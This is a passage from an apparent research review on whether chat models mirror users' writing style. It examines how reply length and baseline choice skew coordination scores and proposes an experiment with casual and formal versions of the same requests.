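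In some requests, the model has a third role, as a ghostwriter. For *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version had hedges such as "maybe", tag questions, "we" and adjectives such as "lovely", all of which women use more on average. The other was direct and had none of these.

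GPT-4's documents were more formal for direct requests than for hedged ones in all three categories. Their politeness did not differ significantly, although the hedged requests contained 7 to 60 times as many politeness markers. Van Koevering and Field take this to mean that models set politeness by the kind of document. That seems reasonable, since someone who asks for a resignation letter in a chatty way doesn't usually want a chatty letter. A low score on this task is therefore weak evidence of how a model speaks to the user.

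Prompt format also matters. It is apparently why Kou and colleagues report two very different informal-matching ratios for the same base OLMo 2 model.

Researchers could check part of the role problem with existing data. In the DailyDialog conversations, the models sometimes replaced a customer and sometimes a shop assistant or hotel employee. If tuned models mirror more when they play the person who helps, the unfamiliar role explains some of their lower scores.

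### Longer replies can raise or lower a score

Turns in the ChatGPT conversations are far longer than those in the human dialogues that Blevins compares them with. Her token and turn counts imply about 427 tokens per turn for English WildChat, 40 for the Ubuntu chats and 28 for DailyDialog. A "turn" here seems to mean a message and its reply, because she sampled conversations of two to ten such pairs and lists an average of six turns. She doesn't give separate lengths for users and ChatGPT, but in the GPT-4o conversations that Chen and colleagues studied, the median user message had 18 tokens and the median reply had 271.

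This matters because the coordination score records only whether a reply contains a word at all, and a long reply has more chances to contain it. If a model uses a word with probability *p* at each position, the chance that a reply of *n* words contains it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance per word of writing "invoice" when the subject is invoices and a 0.01% chance when it isn't. A 20-word reply then has a 9.5% chance of containing the word if it is about invoices and a 0.2% chance if it isn't. For a 400-word reply, the chances are 86.5% and 3.9%.

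Suppose that a tenth of users' messages are about invoices, and that only those messages contain the word "invoice". The model's coordination score on that word is 0.084 if it writes 20-word replies and 0.743 if it writes 400-word replies, even though its style and its rate of using the word are the same in both cases.

With these invented rates, 32-word replies would score 0.13 and 140-word replies 0.44, close to the noun scores Blevins found for DailyDialog speakers and ChatGPT. The calculation shows that length could account for all of ChatGPT's lead, but it can't estimate how much comes from length because real nouns vary in frequency.

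Very common function words are different because the user's message can hardly make them more likely. Almost any 100-word reply contains an article, whatever the user wrote. The table, again using invented rates, shows how much more likely a reply is to contain a word when the user's message contained it than when it didn't.

| Word or class | Rate per word if the user used it | Rate if not | Gap, 20-word reply | Gap, 100-word reply | Gap, 400-word reply |
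|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A topic noun | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.093 | 0.384 | 0.826 |
| Negations | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.166 | 0.385 | 0.132 |
| Articles | 6% | 5% | 0.068 | 0.004 | 0.000 |

Longer replies raise the noun score and reduce the article score to zero, even though this model uses more articles when the user does. For negations, the gap is largest in replies of about 110 words. This might be one reason negation stands out so much in ChatGPT's scores, though nobody seems to have tested it.

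The length of the earlier turn matters as well. The coordination score can be rewritten as

(share of exchanges where both turns have the feature − share expected by chance) / share of earlier turns that have it

Suppose that 40% of user messages and 80% of ChatGPT's contain a conjunction. By chance, both turns would contain one in 32% of exchanges. If the actual figure is 34%, regardless of who speaks first, the excess is 0.02. Dividing this by the other speaker's rate gives ChatGPT a score of 0.02/0.40 = 0.05 and users a score of 0.02/0.80 = 0.025. ChatGPT appears to mirror twice as much as users do, although the association between neighboring turns is equally strong in both directions.

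The published scores fit this pattern. ChatGPT's lead over its users is smallest for prepositions, which even a short message is likely to contain, and largest for negations, which most short messages lack. Blevins chose a one-way score to separate the two speakers, but it doesn't fully separate them when one writes much more than the other. Her paper doesn't give the share of messages that contain each class of word, so readers can't work out how much of the lead this difference in length explains.

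The study by Chen and colleagues doesn't have this problem. Their similarity measure gives the same result whichever turn comes first, and the random baseline pairs a user's message with a GPT-4o reply in both directions. They still found that GPT-4o follows its users more than they follow it, with 1.8 times as much similarity above that baseline.

Researchers can control for length by scoring only the first 20 or 50 words of every reply, or by measuring how often a feature appears per word instead of whether it appears at all. Kou and colleagues count realizations per 100 words when a reply offers few places for a dialect feature to appear. Blevins and colleagues capped replies at 40 tokens, which prevents the largest differences, but replies under the cap can still differ several-fold in length.

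### What each baseline removes

A model that writes casually to everyone would probably score highly on the formality scale with a casual simulated user in the benchmark by Rahman and colleagues, because the scale rewards "similar informal language, abbreviations, slang phrases" and doesn't test how the model writes to anyone else. A formal user would give it a lower score, so its average would depend on the mix of users.

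In a collection of casual dialogues, the same model could score higher than either a random human line or the original one, since its usual style may suit the collection better than an average line does. The base models got high scores on quantifiers this way, by leaving them out.

Scoring the model's replies against strangers' messages, as Chen and colleagues did, would remove most of that advantage, but not the effect of a shared topic. Shuffling the turns within each conversation, as Wang and colleagues did, keeps the topic and speakers the same and changes only the order. This method can detect mirroring that increases during a conversation, but it would miss mirroring that is strong and even throughout.

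Comparing a model's replies to two versions of the same request removes the effects of the topic and of the model's fixed habits. Of the studies in the first table, only the one by Kou and colleagues works this way. The high scores in ChatGPT logs include resemblance that comes from a shared topic, so they don't contradict that study's very low scores for chat models.

### A steady level and a missing trend

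Wang and colleagues measured complexity by turning each sentence into a tree that links every word to the word it depends on. One measure is the depth of the tree, another is the average distance between linked words, and a third is the share of links that span more than three words. A fourth is the average of the tree's depth and the number of words per head, where a head is a word that others depend on. "Es gibt drei Runden" ("There are three rounds") has four words, three heads (counting the root of the tree) and a depth of three, so it scores (4/3 + 3)/2, or about 2.17.

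One study divided every conversation into eight phases. It counted a conversation as converging if the gap between the speakers was smaller in the last phase than in the first and had narrowed at least twice along the way. It then shuffled the turns many times to estimate how often this would happen by chance.

The chats came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between users and 25 language models. On the combined measure, 41.2% of the English chats converged, compared with 47.3% after shuffling. English and German chats converged less often than shuffled ones on all four measures. In the board-game conversations, 76% converged, compared with 47.8% after shuffling.

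The contrast with people is weaker than those numbers suggest. Wang and colleagues count four of their five human collections as converging, but they accept p-values up to 0.1. CANDOR, a collection of English video calls, meets that threshold on one of four measures (p = 0.066). On the combined measure, its conversations converged less often than shuffled ones (38.7% against 48.2%), as did the chats. The strongest human results come from two collections with only 50 and 33 conversations.

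A further test, which compares the pattern of all four measures at once, did find convergence in the chats. It can count one speaker's longer links as matching the other's deeper trees. The distance between user and model fell by 0.0156 per phase in English and 0.0174 in German. Among the human collections, the distance fell significantly only in BTSJ, a set of everyday Japanese conversations.

This is hard to interpret. The German result disappeared when the researchers excluded shorter conversations, and the measure doesn't show whether the user or the model adapted to the other. It's also unclear whether either would detect a match between one's tree depth and the other's link length.

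Single measures showed no growth, which is consistent with the mostly steady levels that Chen and colleagues and Blevins both found for the model in ChatGPT logs. If a model adapts at once and then stays at the same level, a test that compares the end of a chat with its beginning will show no growth.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether users matched GPT-4o's grammar, but not the reverse, in 500 of their conversations. As before, users' sentence patterns overlapped more with the replies GPT-4o gave them than with its replies to other users, by 0.022, and the difference didn't grow significantly.

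Kandra and colleagues measured which grammatical rules two copies of GPT-4o used, not how complex their sentences were, so the gradual convergence they saw is easier to reconcile with the other findings than it looks. Two speakers can pick up each other's constructions while one keeps writing eight-word sentences and the other forty-word ones. The copies were also only conversing, whereas a user makes requests and the model answers them. Those different roles may keep the user's and the model's sentences different however long the conversation continues.

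Wang and colleagues say they can't answer whether larger models converge more, because they pooled all 25 models. Separating the models might not help much, because only 7,850 of the 476,737 English chats were long enough to analyze, or about 314 per model if they were evenly spread.

Most studies of growth also use unusually long conversations. The average English chat in the collection has 1.65 turns on each side, while Chen and colleagues required at least five exchanges and Blevins's sample averaged six. For a typical user, the first reply is most of the conversation, so the high similarity in GPT-4o's first replies may matter more in practice than any later trend.

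### Comparisons that survive

A comparison is safest when only the training stage changes. Blevins and colleagues gave the base and tuned versions of each model the same dialogues, instruction and length cap. Kou and colleagues gave each model the same requests in the same template before and after preference training. The two results can't be averaged, but each can show whether mirroring rose or fell without converting one score into another. The direction may still depend on the kind of conversation, since tuning hardly changed the function-word scores in radio interviews.

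The claim that chat models mirror more than people do is less secure than the claim that they mirror their users more than their users mirror them. The best baseline for assistants would be people answering the same messages in writing, at similar length, and none of the studies in the first table has one. Comparing a model's line with the original speaker's line at the same point in a script is fair, but it shows only how models play characters.

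### Gaps in model coverage

The comparisons by size stop at 70 billion parameters, and the logs that researchers have used to measure mirroring of function words stop at GPT-4o. All the ChatGPT logs come from one company, which Blevins lists as a limitation. This limitation is important because even the tuned Gemma and Llama models differ considerably.

Besides the ten model lines with every stage released, Kou and colleagues compared the base and final versions of 12 other model families, including newer ones such as Qwen3.5. Informal matching fell in all 12, and matching of British spelling fell in nine. The base models varied widely in how much they matched informal writing. The informal ratio fell from 0.385 to 0.012 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and from 0.043 to 0.007 in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The final models are all nearly unresponsive to casual writing, so the size of the drop depends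 mostly on the base model.

*Back in Style* (2026) tested how well models, including larger ones from 2026, play an assigned user. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.236 for keeping to the intended style when the instructions described the user as an archetype, and 0.634 when they defined the style explicitly. GPT-5 mini rose from 0.153 to 0.573, while Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed near zero. The largest gains were in features that assistants normally leave out, such as chat acronyms and words in capitals.

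These scores measure how well a model follows a description of a style, and there is no user's style for it to pick up. They suggest that some current models can write casually when told exactly how, as older models did with dialect. They don't show how much Claude Opus 5 changes its style when a user just writes "lol". No published study seems to have measured function-word mirroring in the largest 2026 chat models.

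### A decisive experiment

An experiment that would settle most of this question needs one family of models in several sizes, with a version saved after each stage of training. Every version would answer the same requests, each written once casually and once formally. The experiment would use no system prompt, because a rule about tone could itself produce or suppress mirroring.

The outcome is the difference between the two replies divided by the difference between the two requests. Suppose the casual requests have 8 contractions per 100 words and the formal ones have none. The table shows three invented models.

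| Model | Contractions per 100 words, reply to casual request | Reply to formal request | Difference | Share of the users' difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts to the user | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| Formal with everyone | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Casual with everyone | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

The difference between a model's two replies shows that the third model adapts no more than the second, because a fixed style appears in both replies and cancels out. The topic also cancels out, as long as the two requests ask for the same thing. A style-matching score on the casual requests alone would instead rank the third model first.

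Meeting that condition takes work. When Van Koevering and Field had people check 60 of GPT-4's rewritten requests, a majority judged that 57 kept the original task. But the rewritten requests seemed less realistic than real ones (3.84 against 4.37 out of 5). Their study is a partial precedent for the design, but it used four unrelated tuned models, so it can't isolate the effect of size or training stage.

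To control length, the researchers could score only the first 50 words of each reply. Asking for 50-word replies would be simpler, but the instruction could change the style, and base models might ignore it. They should also leave out phrases copied from the request, as Kou and colleagues did, so that quoting the user doesn't count as adopting their style. They would need to use the same prompt format at every stage, and should also run the base models in a second format, because the format changed the base OLMo 2 model's score so much.

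Kou and colleagues have already done much of this with four sizes of OLMo 2. They sampled two replies per request from each of three random seeds, so each model gave 1,722 replies to each version of the requests. Four sizes can't establish a trend, so a longer series is still needed, as is a human baseline. The models in that series would probably have to be trained for the purpose, with the same data at every size. The baseline would be easier to collect, since people could answer the same casual and formal requests in writing, without being told what the study is about.

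Adding a few follow-up messages would make the experiment more useful. After the first reply, half of the casual users could switch to formal writing and half of the formal users to casual. If the model's style changes with the next message, it's following the latest turn. If it changes slowly or not at all, the opening message or the model's first reply has set the style for the rest of the conversation.
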